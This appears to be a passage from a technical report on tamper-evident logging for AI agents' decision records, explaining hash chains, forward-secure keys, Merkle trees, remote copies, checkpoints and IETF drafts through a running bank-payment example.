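No logging method can make a compromised machine write true records. Once intruders fully control the machine, they control the program that creates the entries and the keys that sign them. Gandhi and colleagues call all entries after that moment "worthless". Avizheh and colleagues don't try to prevent false entries, because an intruder who holds the keys can always add them without being detected.

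Writing the record before the action doesn't help when an attacker controls the program that writes it. A compromised payment program can store a false reason for a transfer, sign it, wait for the disk to confirm and only then release the money. The result would look like a perfect real-time record. Protecting records quickly helps only with those written before the takeover, because the intruder can no longer change them.

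An investigator therefore needs to know when the takeover happened, but the evidence for that is often in the records most likely to be missing. If intruders controlled the bank's decision server for three days, about 15 million payment records would be open to doubt. If nobody could date the takeover, the bank would have to doubt every record made since someone last established that the server was sound. For those payments, it would have to rely on records from machines the intruders hadn't reached, such as the payment network's. These would show which transfers went out, but not why the model approved them.

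## Making later changes to the record detectable

An intruder who controls a server can write false records from then on, but can't change earlier records in a well-designed log without being detected. The simplest such design is a hash chain, which needs no secret key. Its weaknesses led researchers to develop methods based on changing keys, running tags and hash trees.

### Linking each record to the one before

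In a hash chain, the hash of each record also covers the hash of the record before it:

hash of record i = H(hash of record i − 1, record i)

Here H is a hash function. Suppose the bank logs three decisions. The hashes in the table are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | What the hash covers | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked, 4,000 euros | 0000 and record 1 | 7c1e |
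| 2 | Allowed, 60 euros | 7c1e and record 2 | a93f |
| 3 | Blocked, 900 euros | a93f and record 3 | 15d8 |

If someone later changes the first amount to 400 euros, the hash of record 1 becomes, say, b052. If they replace 7c1e with b052, record 2 no longer matches its own hash, which was computed using 7c1e. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 3 would also break a link. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute every hash from record 1 onwards, which changes the final hash to, say, 60c4.

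Anyone who holds the whole log can change a record and rebuild the chain. At one microsecond per hash, rebuilding it for the bank's 150 million monthly records would take two and a half minutes. The new chain would be as consistent as the old one, so only someone who had kept the value 15d8 out of the forger's reach could detect the change. A hash chain is still useful because one short value is much easier to protect than millions of records.

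*AIVS* (2026), a draft published by the internet standards body IETF, proposes such a chain for AI agents' actions. Each row records one action with its inputs, outputs, time and cost. A "proof bundle" contains the log, a signature, the public key and a program that checks them. An auditor should get the key and the program from a separate source. Otherwise, a forger could rebuild the chain, sign it with a new key and put that key in the bundle, and the check would pass.

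### Using each key only once

A message authentication code stops a forger who doesn't have the secret key. But the machine that writes the log needs the key, so an intruder who takes over the machine can find the key and compute new codes for all the old records.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by changing the key after every record. A journal version followed as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Their scheme has a logging machine that an attacker might take over, such as an electronic wallet, and a trusted machine that sees the log only occasionally. It works as follows:

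1. Before logging begins, the two machines agree on a random starting key.
2. For each record, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the newest hash.
3. It hashes the current key to get the next one.
4. It erases the current key.

An intruder who arrives after record 500 finds key 501. From it they can compute key 502 and all later keys, but they would have to reverse the hash function to get key 500. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute all 500 keys and check the log. Each code covers the newest hash in the chain, so once the trusted machine has recomputed the chain, it only needs to check the last code to confirm every record before it. But an intruder who takes control just before step 4 gets the key for the record the machine has just written and can replace that one record.

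The scheme fails if an old key survives somewhere in the machine. Mishra and Sekar describe their precautions against this in *Sealing the Window*, which presents their logging system, WinSeal. It holds new keys in memory that the operating system never copies to disk. It erases them with a special command, because a compiler may remove an ordinary instruction to overwrite data that the program won't read again. Linux may still occasionally move a key within memory and leave an old copy behind, but Mishra and Sekar consider this risk minor.

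Schneier and Kelsey's scheme also encrypts each record with a separate key that depends on the type of record, so the trusted machine can give someone the keys for certain types only. A bank could let an outside reviewer read the blocked transfers but not the approved ones, and the reviewer couldn't use those keys to forge a record.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that if the logging machine always had a fast, reliable connection, it could send each record to the trusted machine at once. Changing keys are useful for records still on the logging machine, such as those on an infected server that the defenders have disconnected.

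### Deleting the end of the log

An intruder who removes record 250 of 500 breaks the chain, but if they remove records 481 to 500 instead, the other 480 still form a valid chain with valid codes. The crash in Shaw's refund example left a log in the same state.

The intruder can't hide this deletion if the log continues, because the next record would need key 481. The machine has erased that key, and the intruder has only key 501 and later ones. The intruder therefore has to stop the log and hope the auditor blames a crash.

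Schneier and Kelsey use a closing record to reveal when a log has been cut short. When a log ends normally, the machine writes a final entry and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives afterwards can't shorten the log and add a new closing record, because the machine no longer has the key for that position. If the closing record is missing, either the log is still running, the machine crashed or someone cut off the end. This works well for a log with a natural end, such as the record of a single task done by an AI agent.

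A bank's payment log may run for months without closing, so the auditor can instead have the machine log a new message just before the inspection. *Faster Yet Safer*, by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, mentions this remedy for earlier systems. If records 481 to 500 are missing, the new message should carry a code made with key 481, and the machine can't produce that code.

Hoang and colleagues built a system, QuickLog2, that doesn't need this extra step. It combines the codes of all records into one running tag with an operation called XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. With codes of only four bits, three records might give these tags:

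| Record | Its authentication code | Running tag |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0000 |
| 1 | 0110 | 0110 |
| 2 | 1011 | 1101 |
| 3 | 1100 | 0001 |

The machine keeps only the latest tag, 0001. To delete record 3 unnoticed, an intruder would have to restore the previous tag, 1101. That requires the code 1100, but the machine has already erased the key that produced it. An intruder has a one in 16 chance of guessing a four-bit tag, but only about a one in 18 billion billion chance of guessing a 64-bit tag.

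XOR gives the same result in any order, so this method is safe only if each record has its own key. If the records "account locked" and "payment approved" shared a key, an intruder could swap them without changing the tag, and the bank would appear to have approved the payment before it locked the account. With separate keys, swapping the records changes both codes.

QuickLog2's single tag also saves space. KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores a code with every record, needs about 5% more storage. But if one record is altered, QuickLog2's check fails for the whole log, and the auditor can't tell which records are still sound.

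### How Nitro finds the sound part of a log

Nitro, the system by Zhao and colleagues, keeps a running tag too, but from time to time it also saves an encrypted copy. For each record it updates the tag as follows:

T ← T ⊕ MAC(K, M)

T is the tag, K is the current key, M is the record and ⊕ is XOR. Nitro then uses a secret value, called the state, to compute a new state, a new key and a mask, and immediately overwrites the old state and key. It saves a copy of the tag combined with the mask by XOR. The auditor knows the starting secrets and can recompute every tag and mask.

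Suppose a log has 100,000 records, Nitro saves a tag every 1,000 records, and an intruder alters record 73,412. The auditor's tags match the saved ones up to record 73,000, but not from record 74,000 onwards. The first 73,000 records are therefore sound, but the other 27,000 remain in doubt, even though the intruder changed only one. If Nitro had saved a tag after every record, the auditor could have confirmed the first 73,411 records.

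The saved tags must be encrypted. Otherwise, an intruder could delete everything after record 73,000 and present the tag saved at that point as the current one.

Nitro computes the code while the program's call to the operating system is still in progress. Hoang and colleagues explain that most earlier systems for Linux put records in a queue and protected them a little later. In an attack published in 2020, researchers gained full control of the machine and changed the records during that delay. Nitro avoids the queue by using eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small, automatically checked programs into the running core of the operating system. This also spares administrators from rebuilding the operating system, which KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 require.

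If the processor's cores shared a single tag, they would have to take turns updating it. Nitro gives each core its own key, state and tag, so they can all work at once. On the 36-core test machine, the keys and states took up 1.2 kilobytes. KennyLoggings prepares 200,000 keys in advance, which take up 3.2 megabytes and give an intruder more to steal. But separate tags don't establish the order of records from different cores, so the auditor has to sort those by their timestamps. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, sorting by timestamp gave the same order of events as a central log.

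### Nitro under heavy load

Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests, 30 times each, on systems that record the calls programs make to Linux. One system, eAudit, is fast but can't detect tampering. The researchers also tested a version of eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added. The table shows how many records each system lost under the heaviest load.

| System | Detects tampering | Records lost, lowest to highest test |
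|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31–98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography | Yes | 10–52% |
| eAudit | No | 0–5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0–2% |

In the stress tests, Nitro added 10 to 25 times less processing time than earlier secure systems. With ordinary programs, such as a web browser and a web server, it added 2 to 10 times less.

QuickLog2 lost so many records largely because it builds on Linux's auditd, which discards records when it can't keep up. But eAudit, which lost few records by itself, lost up to half of all records once it also had to compute the codes. A fast logger can therefore lose many records when combined with good cryptography, so designers need to test the two together.

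Losing even a few records can also cause a false alarm. Nitro adds a record's code to the tag before passing the record on. If a full buffer then drops the record, the auditor's tags stop matching, just as they would after a deletion.

Nitro is fast partly because it keeps protected records in memory for up to about 1.2 seconds before writing them to disk. Zhao and colleagues see no harm in this, because an intruder with full control could alter the disk as easily as the memory, and the auditor would notice either way. But a power cut would erase records still in memory. A bank that used the same delays for its 58 payment decisions a second could lose about 70 records in one power cut.

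The researchers also tested Nitro against two known attacks, 20 times each. It detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the unaltered records. For this test it saved a tag after every record, more often than it does in normal use.

### Numbered keys in WinSeal

Mishra and Sekar's WinSeal numbers every record and uses that number to choose the record's key. If record 5,000 is lost, the auditor sees the gap and can still check record 5,001 with its own key. The processor's cores take turns getting numbers but compute their codes in parallel. The numbers also fix the order of records across all cores, which Nitro's separate tags can't do.

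An attacker without administrator rights could exploit this tolerance for lost records by overloading the machine until it drops the records of the attack. The auditor might then dismiss the gap as an ordinary loss. Mishra and Sekar let the administrator decide whether to treat a missing number as a sign of an attack.

WinSeal also shortens the exposure window by sending records to a separate server. In tests, nine out of ten records left the machine within 5 milliseconds, and the longest delay was under 10 milliseconds. Of 15 recent ways of gaining full control of a Linux machine that Mishra and Sekar looked at, the fastest took 8 milliseconds. An intruder would therefore usually be too late to delete the records of the break-in. The authentication codes are a second defence in case the intruder is faster or the network fails.

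On demanding workloads, WinSeal slowed programs by 9.5% without the codes and 15% with them. Mishra and Sekar put Nitro's slowdown at 6%, but estimate that Nitro leaves records exposed to deletion about a thousand times longer than WinSeal does. A machine that is often offline gains little from WinSeal's fast sending, so the choice for such a machine depends more on how often it loses records.

Published figures for how much tamper-evident logging slows a system depend heavily on the test load. In their designers' tests, KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 caused slowdowns of around 10%. Mishra and Sekar measured 2,000 to 3,000% on eight cores, but got about the same low figures as the designers when they used the same light loads. In one of QuickLog2's original tests, a single client produced 4,000 events a second, while Mishra and Sekar's heavier tests produced hundreds of thousands.

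These differences matter for logs of everything an operating system does, but much less for decision records. QuickLog2 takes about 205 nanoseconds to protect a 256-byte record. At 1,000 decisions a second, that uses 0.02% of one processor core. A team that records only decisions can therefore choose the method that is easiest to check and maintain.

### When the operator might change the log

Keys that change over time protect old records from an intruder who arrives later, but not from an operator who was dishonest from the start. A bank that generates its own starting key can secretly keep a copy, then change a record years later and recompute all the codes. Because the bank and the auditor share the key, the codes also can't settle a dispute between them.

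In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) assume that the operator can never be trusted. The operator has to sign and publish a checkpoint after each new record and prove to outsiders that the log still agrees with the earlier checkpoints.

The last hash of a hash chain could serve as a checkpoint, but to prove that a record belongs to the chain, the operator would have to supply the hashes needed to recompute every later link. In a log of 80 million events, that is 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach instead use a tree, which reduces the proof to about 3 kilobytes.

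This structure, a Merkle tree, combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. For eight records it looks like this:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | h1–8 |
| Groups of four | h1–4, h5–8 |
| Pairs | h1–2, h3–4, h5–6, h7–8 |
| Single records | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |

Each hash above the bottom row is computed from two hashes in the row below. For example, h1–4 is the hash of h1–2 and h3–4 together. The root therefore depends on all eight records and can serve as the checkpoint.

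**Inclusion proofs.** Suppose record 3 is the blocked transfer, and the customer's lawyer has the root and wants to know whether the record was in the log. The bank supplies the record and three hashes: h4, h1–2 and h5–8. The lawyer then makes four calculations:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Combine h3 with h4 to get h3–4.
3. Combine h1–2 with h3–4 to get h1–4.
4. Combine h1–4 with h5–8 to get the root.

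If the result matches the lawyer's root, the record was in the log in exactly this form. A bank that had altered the record would need other hashes that lead to the same root, and nobody can feasibly find those. The lawyer can check this without seeing any other customer's record.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for 100,000 records needs 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes. The documentation of Quipu-Log, a logging program that uses these trees, gives 20 hashes and 640 bytes for a million records. The bank's 150 million monthly records would need 28 hashes, or 896 bytes, which is small enough to e-mail to the customer.

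An auditor also needs a **consistency proof**, which shows that the log behind a new root still begins with the old records, unchanged. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six records. That root was the hash of h1–4 and h5–6 together. After two more records arrive, the bank supplies h1–4, h5–6 and h7–8. The auditor hashes the first two together and checks that the result matches the saved root. The auditor then hashes h5–6 with h7–8 to get h5–8, and hashes h1–4 with h5–8 to check the new root. If both roots match, they come from the same h1–4 and h5–6, so the first six records haven't changed.

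Laurie, Messeri and Stradling write in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that this proof needs at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof, so at most 18 hashes for 100,000 records. Their protocol is for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. It adds one prefix before hashing a record and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off two joined hashes as a record.

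Whoever submits a certificate to such a log gets a signed timestamp, which works much like Beshane's receipts. Anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof from the log's operator. If the operator can't supply one, that is evidence of a fault or fraud.

### Checking the tree and searching it

Neither kind of proof helps if nobody asks for it. Crosby and Wallach warn that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can tamper with the records it covers. Auditors can save work by checking a random selection, but this is much better at catching repeated tampering than a single forgery. If they check one checkpoint in ten, an operator who issues 50 false ones has a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, but an operator who issues only one has a 90% chance. An operator could also show different roots to different people, so auditors have to compare the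 roots they receive with one another.

Crosby and Wallach also extended the tree so that an auditor can check the results of a search. The bank could mark every blocked transfer when it logs it, and each hash higher up would carry the mark if any record below it did. The bank could then give a regulator all the marked records and a proof that it had left none out. The regulator could skip any branch without a mark, so the bank wouldn't have to show the approved transfers. But a blocked transfer that the bank never marked or never logged wouldn't appear.

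The same technique lets an operator delete old records under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. A bank that must erase customers' data after a certain time could do so and keep the rest of the log verifiable.

In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, and 10,500 when another machine computed the signatures. Even the lower figure is three times the bank's peak of 580 payments a second.

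### False, missing and deleted records

If the check succeeds, the auditor knows that nobody has changed the protected records since the system computed their codes or published the root. A record that was wrong from the start also passes the check.

The check can also succeed if the system left records out before protecting the rest. Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro, does this deliberately to save space. If the same program repeats the same call with the same details within a second, Nitro-R drops the repetition before computing a code for it. This removed 88% of the records in the stress tests and about half with ordinary programs. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for banks and other users who need a more complete log. Under the same rule, three identical refunds issued by an AI agent within a second could appear as one.

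None of these methods can prevent an intruder from deleting the log. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion requires storage that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout. Investigators who find records missing still don't know what those records contained. According to Mishra and Sekar, investigators must then assume that the intruder compromised everything on the machine, including its data files.

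An intruder who wants to stay hidden for months may still leave the log alone, because a deletion will show up at the next check, whereas nobody may ever read the incriminating records. But an intruder who has already taken the money and only wants to hide how they got in has little reason not to delete them.

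## Keeping copies and checkpoints out of the operator's reach

Suppose the customer with the blocked transfer sues the bank, and the bank produces a log in which every hash, code and signature is valid. If only the bank has held the log, this proves little, because the bank could have written all of it the week before. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) acknowledges the same weakness in a recorder for AI agents on personal computers.

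The bank could also withhold the log and blame a crash, or keep two equally valid logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the customer. Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)*, points out that auditors most need a reliable log when the operator has a reason to present a false one.

Moving the log to another of the bank's servers doesn't solve this. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), such a log may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. Someone else has to hold a copy of the records or a checkpoint.

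### Write-once storage and remote copies

Write-once storage lets users add data but not change or delete it. It works well against an intruder who takes over a server through the network. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient for internal audits when combined with a hash chain. But a bank that owns the device can withhold it, or fill a new one with a rewritten log.

A remote copy is the only safeguard that always preserves the full contents. For the copy to be useful in a dispute with the bank, another organisation has to hold it, and that organisation then has the customers' data too. The bank would have to send 114 gigabytes a day, at about 23 kilobytes per payment (the size of the two-part record described earlier). By comparison, a 32-byte checkpoint every minute adds up to 46 kilobytes a day.

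Many companies already stream their logs to a central server of their own. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020) objects that everyone then has to trust that server, which runs complex software that a capable intruder could probably break into. The researchers knew of no documented case of such a break-in, but their own system doesn't rely on a single server.

### Custos

Custos uses Intel SGX, a processor feature that isolates a small program and its keys from everything else on the computer, including the operating system. Each computer in the network runs such a program, and the computers check one another:

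1. When the operating system records an event, the protected program adds it to a running hash.
2. Every ten seconds, each computer picks a few others at random and asks for their latest records.
3. The protected program on the other computer signs its running hash, and the computer sends the records with the signature.
4. The computer that asked checks the signature and keeps a copy. If the check fails or no answer arrives in time, it alerts the administrator.

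Custos is fast because it signs only on request from another computer. It takes 0.92 microseconds per event, compared with about 790 for an earlier system that also used SGX. It slowed the test programs by at most 6.4% and increased network traffic by less than 3%.

Paccagnella and colleagues replayed a recorded attack on one of 100 cloud computers, each of which checked four others every ten seconds. Once the intruder had full control, it erased the log. The other computers already had copies of everything except the last two seconds, which included the records of how the intruder had gained full control. One of them detected the deletion three seconds after the erasure. The cloud computers lacked SGX, so the protected program ran in simulation.

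An intruder who controls many computers could try to collect and delete all copies of a record. Suppose a computer sends each record to 4 of 100 others, chosen at random, and the intruder controls 50 of those 100. The chance that all four copies go to computers the intruder controls is 50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98 × 47/97, or 5.9%. With ten copies, it is 0.06%.

Custos mainly protects an organisation from intruders, and gives outsiders less protection from the organisation itself. A dishonest bank could delete the copies on all its own machines. It couldn't easily forge old records, because the processor protects the signing key, but it would still control which events reach the protected program. Custos also can't distinguish a deliberate shutdown from a power failure, so an administrator has to investigate both.

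### Lodging a checkpoint with someone else

A timestamping authority receives a hash and returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a certain time. In *Mandato*, Racioppi (2026) plans to use this for a program that checks AI agents' actions against signed permissions. Under EU law, data with a timestamp from an approved provider are presumed intact, so anyone who disputes this has to show otherwise. The program is still under construction, and Racioppi has not yet measured its performance.

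The authority signs any hash it receives and doesn't check that a new one continues the same log. A bank could therefore obtain timestamps for two different logs and later present whichever suits it. To prevent this, outsiders need to know in advance which series of checkpoints counts.

A public transparency log makes the series visible to everyone, but whoever runs the log could still show different versions to different people. Witnesses guard against this. A witness is an outside organisation that signs a new root only after a consistency proof shows that it continues the last root the witness signed. If there are n witnesses and a root needs k signatures to count, two conflicting roots must share some signers:

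witnesses who signed both ≥ 2k − n

If three of five witnesses must approve each root, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting roots accepted. If four must approve, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but the log can't issue valid roots while two witnesses are offline. Kamimura suggests also recording the log's roots with an unrelated service, in case the log's operator colludes with the company under investigation.

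A blockchain is a database that many computers maintain jointly so that no single participant can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that it is the only option that doesn't require the parties to a dispute to agree beforehand on whom to trust. They compared it with the alternatives on paper but didn't test them.

| Safeguard | What an outsider must trust | Delay until protected | Main cost | What survives if the operator destroys its own records |
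|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever holds the device | One write | Special hardware | Nothing, if the operator holds the device |
| Remote copy | Whoever holds the copy | Milliseconds on a good connection | Storage and bandwidth for every record | The full log |
| Protected hardware (Custos) | The processor and the software that feeds it | Usually under 10 seconds until another computer has a copy | Up to 6.4% slower programs | Copies on other computers, if the operator can't reach them |
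| Timestamping authority | The authority | Up to one checkpoint interval | A small fee per checkpoint | A signed hash and time |
| Transparency log with witnesses | That too few witnesses collude | One interval plus the witnesses' checks | Running or paying for the service | The root, and any records the log itself stores |
| Blockchain | That the network keeps running and its history stays fixed | One interval plus the network's confirmation | A fee per checkpoint | The root and its time |

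If the bank wants to place evidence of a decision with an outsider before releasing the payment, a remote copy is usually the best choice because it takes only milliseconds. The system can send checkpoints to an outsider in the background without delaying any decision.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues built the Agent Flight Recorder for disputes between organisations over what an AI agent did. For a $450 refund, its eight fields might look like this:

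| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The agent proposes a refund of $450 for order 8812 |
| Policy evaluation | Refund rule, version 7: ask a person |
| Human approval | Supervisor 14 approved at 10:02:31, with the text the supervisor saw |
| Execution | The exact request sent to the payment service |
| Effects | The service's reply and reference number |
| Context provenance | Hash of the customer's e-mail; live system, not a test |
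| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and the refund tool |
| Delegation provenance | The customer-service agent asked for the refund and may approve up to $500 |

Separate fields for intent and execution let an investigator see whether the request changed after the model proposed it. They also make searching easier. In a simulated incident, searching the text of an ordinary log for rule checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while searching the structured fields returned just that one. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some AI providers may forbid customers from logging it.

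The recorder keeps the events in a hash chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree and combines the tree's root with the previous checkpoint:

new checkpoint = H(root of this batch, previous checkpoint)

It then sends the new checkpoint to a blockchain, along with a hash of the previous one. If an operator later removes a whole batch, the hash stored with the next checkpoint no longer matches the checkpoint before it.

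Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes. The paper describes both figures as added by the system, but plain logging in the same test already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. The test ran on an Apple computer. A synchronous write took about 4 milliseconds on the Apple computer Beshane used, so the 48 microseconds almost certainly don't include waiting for the disk. About one event in 100 took 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to prepare and sign a checkpoint, which a production system could do in the background.

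The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 events by editing events, deleting them, swapping their order and creating a second version of the log. They tried each method at ten positions. The full system detected every attempt and raised no false alarms. The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later event could expose the change. Only the outside checkpoints revealed the second version, because both versions were internally consistent.

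### How often to lodge a checkpoint

Shorter intervals between checkpoints leave fewer recent records exposed to a dishonest operator, but they cost more:

cost = number of records ÷ records per checkpoint × price per checkpoint

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work for 100 checkpoints on a test network and estimated the price from assumed fees. On a "layer 2" network, a cheaper system that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a checkpoint would cost about 0.23 cents. At one checkpoint per 100 events, checkpointing 100,000 events would cost $2.30. On Ethereum itself, each checkpoint would cost $6.89, and the total would be $6,885.

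The table applies these prices to the bank's 58 payments a second, or 150 million a month.

| One checkpoint every | Most records exposed | Monthly cost, layer 2 | Monthly cost, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 records (1.7 seconds) | 100 | $3,440 | $10.3 million |
| 1,000 records (17 seconds) | 1,000 | $344 | $1.03 million |
| Minute | 3,480 | $99 | $297,000 |
| Hour | 208,800 | $1.65 | $4,960 |

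On layer 2, changing from one checkpoint a minute to one an hour would save the bank $97 a month but expose 60 times as many records, so the saving isn't worth it. On Ethereum the same change would save almost $300,000, but the bank could use a cheaper network or a timestamping authority instead of accepting an hour's exposure. The network's confirmation time adds to the exposure in every row, so very short intervals help less than the table suggests.

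A fixed number of records per checkpoint works badly for a quiet system. An agent that acts every five seconds takes more than eight minutes to fill a batch of 100. The recorder should therefore also close any unfilled batch after a set time. One checkpoint a minute would cost about $3.30 a day on layer 2.

An operator can also delay a checkpoint to gain time to change records, so someone outside has to notice when one is late. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent continues to act, and the exposed period grows until the connection returns.

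### Missing events and lost contents

The Agent Flight Recorder does not guarantee a complete log. If an action bypasses the recorder, or the operator drops an event before the recorder closes the batch, the checkpoint will still match the incomplete log. The researchers suggest running the program that carries out the agent's actions on protected hardware, which could prove to an outsider that nobody had modified the program. They haven't built this yet, and checking that a log is complete also requires other evidence.

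A checkpoint also doesn't preserve the log's contents. If the bank loses its records and nobody else has a copy, the published hash still proves that a log existed at that time, which is useful against a bank that denies ever having had one. But nobody can recover the decisions from the hash, so the customer can learn why the model blocked the transfer only if someone kept the record itself. The parties should agree in advance who stores the contents, for how long and who may see them.

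That requirement weakens the main argument for a blockchain. The parties still have to agree on where to find the contents and which blockchain account belongs to the operator, even though they don't have to agree on a trusted authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler for parties who have already chosen an auditor. A bank and its regulator can usually choose one, but two companies whose agents are dealing with each other for the first time may not have done so.

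### Draft standards for agent records

Several people proposed standard formats for such records through the IETF in 2026. Their proposals are individual drafts, which anyone may submit and which don't have the standing of an IETF standard. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews or replaces it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a common record for agents' tool calls, decisions, handovers and errors, with a hash chain for each session. When a session ends, the agent computes one hash covering all of it. But signatures are optional, and the draft only recommends storing the session hash in a separate system, so an operator could follow every mandatory rule and still rewrite the log unnoticed.

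The draft *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires an independent custodian. SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements with a transparency service. The operator signs a record of each important action, such as a payment or a credit decision, and the custodian checks the record's place in the chain of records and returns a receipt. The operator must submit each record within 300 seconds of capturing it, so at the bank's rate 17,400 records could be captured but not yet submitted. The draft sets no limit on the time between the action and its capture. It leaves the method of capture, the storage technology and the erasure of personal data to others. Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and custodian who collude can invent or suppress records.

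The expiry dates printed on these two drafts passed in September and October 2026. Kamimura's July draft describes how existing IETF technologies could fit together but defines no record format or programming interface, so two systems that follow it might be unable to read each other's logs.

Other drafts cover narrower parts of the problem. *Pre-Exec AI Auth SCITT Profile* (Munoz, 2026) covers evidence of permission before an action and leaves evidence of the action itself to other drafts. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) covers both but doesn't specify how to rerun the policy check. Toraman also warns that whoever signed a record isn't necessarily the person who approved the action. *Verifiable ACRs* (IETF, 2026) proposes a signed format for agents' conversations, including their tool calls and reasoning. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines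 SCITT with technical proof of which system produced a record. A team that needs a format now can borrow from these drafts but should expect to change it later.

### Hiding and erasing the contents

Decision records often contain personal data, which the operator may have to keep secret or later delete. But the safeguards above work because nobody can remove what the operator has lodged. The usual solution is to lodge only hashes of the records and keep the records themselves elsewhere, encrypted.

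The Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. If an auditor investigates three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys. The auditor decrypts those events and checks that their hashes match the log, but can't read the others. But if a court orders the operator to hand over a batch key, whoever receives it can read every event in that batch.

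The operator can erase an event by destroying its key and leaving the hash in place, which keeps the chain intact. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a service that authorises agents' tool calls and erases data in a similar way, by clearing the encrypted contents but keeping the row. In the Agent Flight Recorder, deleting an event's key isn't enough, because anyone with the batch key can recompute it, and anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key. A bank that expects requests to erase individual customers' data would do better to give each customer a separate random key and destroy only that key.

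Sharif's draft replaces an erased record with a "tombstone" that gives the date and reason for the deletion. This breaks the next record's link, so the tombstone also holds the original record's hash, and the checking program accepts the break. Any method of erasure gives a dishonest operator a pretext for destroying an incriminating record, so an auditor should ask to see the request that prompted each deletion.

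A hash can also reveal the data it is supposed to hide. Under Emirdag's draft, the operator removes sensitive values from payment records before signing them and keeps a plain hash of each value. Someone who knows which bank issued a card has only about a billion possible numbers to try, which would take about 17 minutes at one microsecond per hash. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this if the operator keeps that value secret.

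The times and sequence numbers of records show how busy an agent is, even if the contents are hidden. If a company publishes a checkpoint after every 100 payments, a competitor can count the checkpoints and estimate its sales. The company can avoid revealing this by publishing checkpoints at fixed times instead.

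## Checking that the record is complete and reconstructing the decision

A log with valid checkpoints may still lack the record an investigator needs, because an inclusion proof covers only records that are in the log. The investigator should therefore look for missing decisions first, then establish the order of events, and only then re-run the disputed decision, because a re-run based on incomplete or misordered records can give the wrong answer.

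### Looking for missing decisions

The simplest check for missing records uses sequence numbers. If the log jumps from decision 7,203 to 7,205, decision 7,204 is missing. This works only if each number is assigned before the record is created. If the logging program assigns the numbers, a decision that never reaches it gets no number, and the log shows no gap. A bank, for example, should therefore use a separate program to number each customer's order when it arrives. Whoever checks the log also needs to get the latest number from outside it, because losing the last 20 records would leave no gap.

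Records kept by other organisations can reveal decisions that never got a number. The payment network has its own list of the bank's transfers, and each should match an approval in the bank's log. The bank has to match them one by one, because similar totals can hide missing records. If the log has 5,000,003 approvals for a day and the network has 5,000,000 transfers, the totals differ by only three, but there might be four transfers without an approval and seven approvals without a transfer. The seven may be payments that failed or are still under way. The four transfers either bypassed the model or were approved but their records are missing.

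A blocked transfer never reaches the network, so the investigator has to compare the log with the orders that customers sent. Each order should have led to one approval or one block. But if the same program writes both the log and the list of orders, a single fault can remove a transfer from both.

If there is no independent list, the bank can send test orders and look for their records. If all 300 test orders appear in the log, the bank is probably losing fewer than 1% of its records, because at a loss rate of 1% the chance of finding all 300 would be about 5%. This test can't expose an operator who deliberately leaves out particular decisions.

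### Stating which records must exist

Sequence numbers can show that a message got lost, but not which events should have produced a message. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution*, propose that the parties set in advance a list of required records and a deadline by which the auditor must have each one.

Their example is a system that disables an account at an outside identity service. If the system goes ahead, the auditor should receive seven records: the instruction, the exact request, the decision, the commitment to send the request, the sending, a status report and the final result. If the system refuses, four are enough: the instruction, the exact request, the decision and the refusal. A missing final result is therefore a gap only if the system went ahead. The auditor needs positive evidence of a refusal and can't infer it from the lack of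 later records. Otherwise, an operator could lose the record of an action and claim that the action never happened.

In the example, the final result is due at time 30 (the paper gives no units). The identity service creates the record at time 25, but the auditor doesn't receive it until time 40.

| Time of the check | What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Six of the seven records | Incomplete |
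| 41 | All seven | Complete, but one record missed its deadline |

The second verdict doesn't make the first one wrong. The creation time of 25 also doesn't prove that the record arrived on time, so an operator can't excuse a late log by pointing to the early times written in it.

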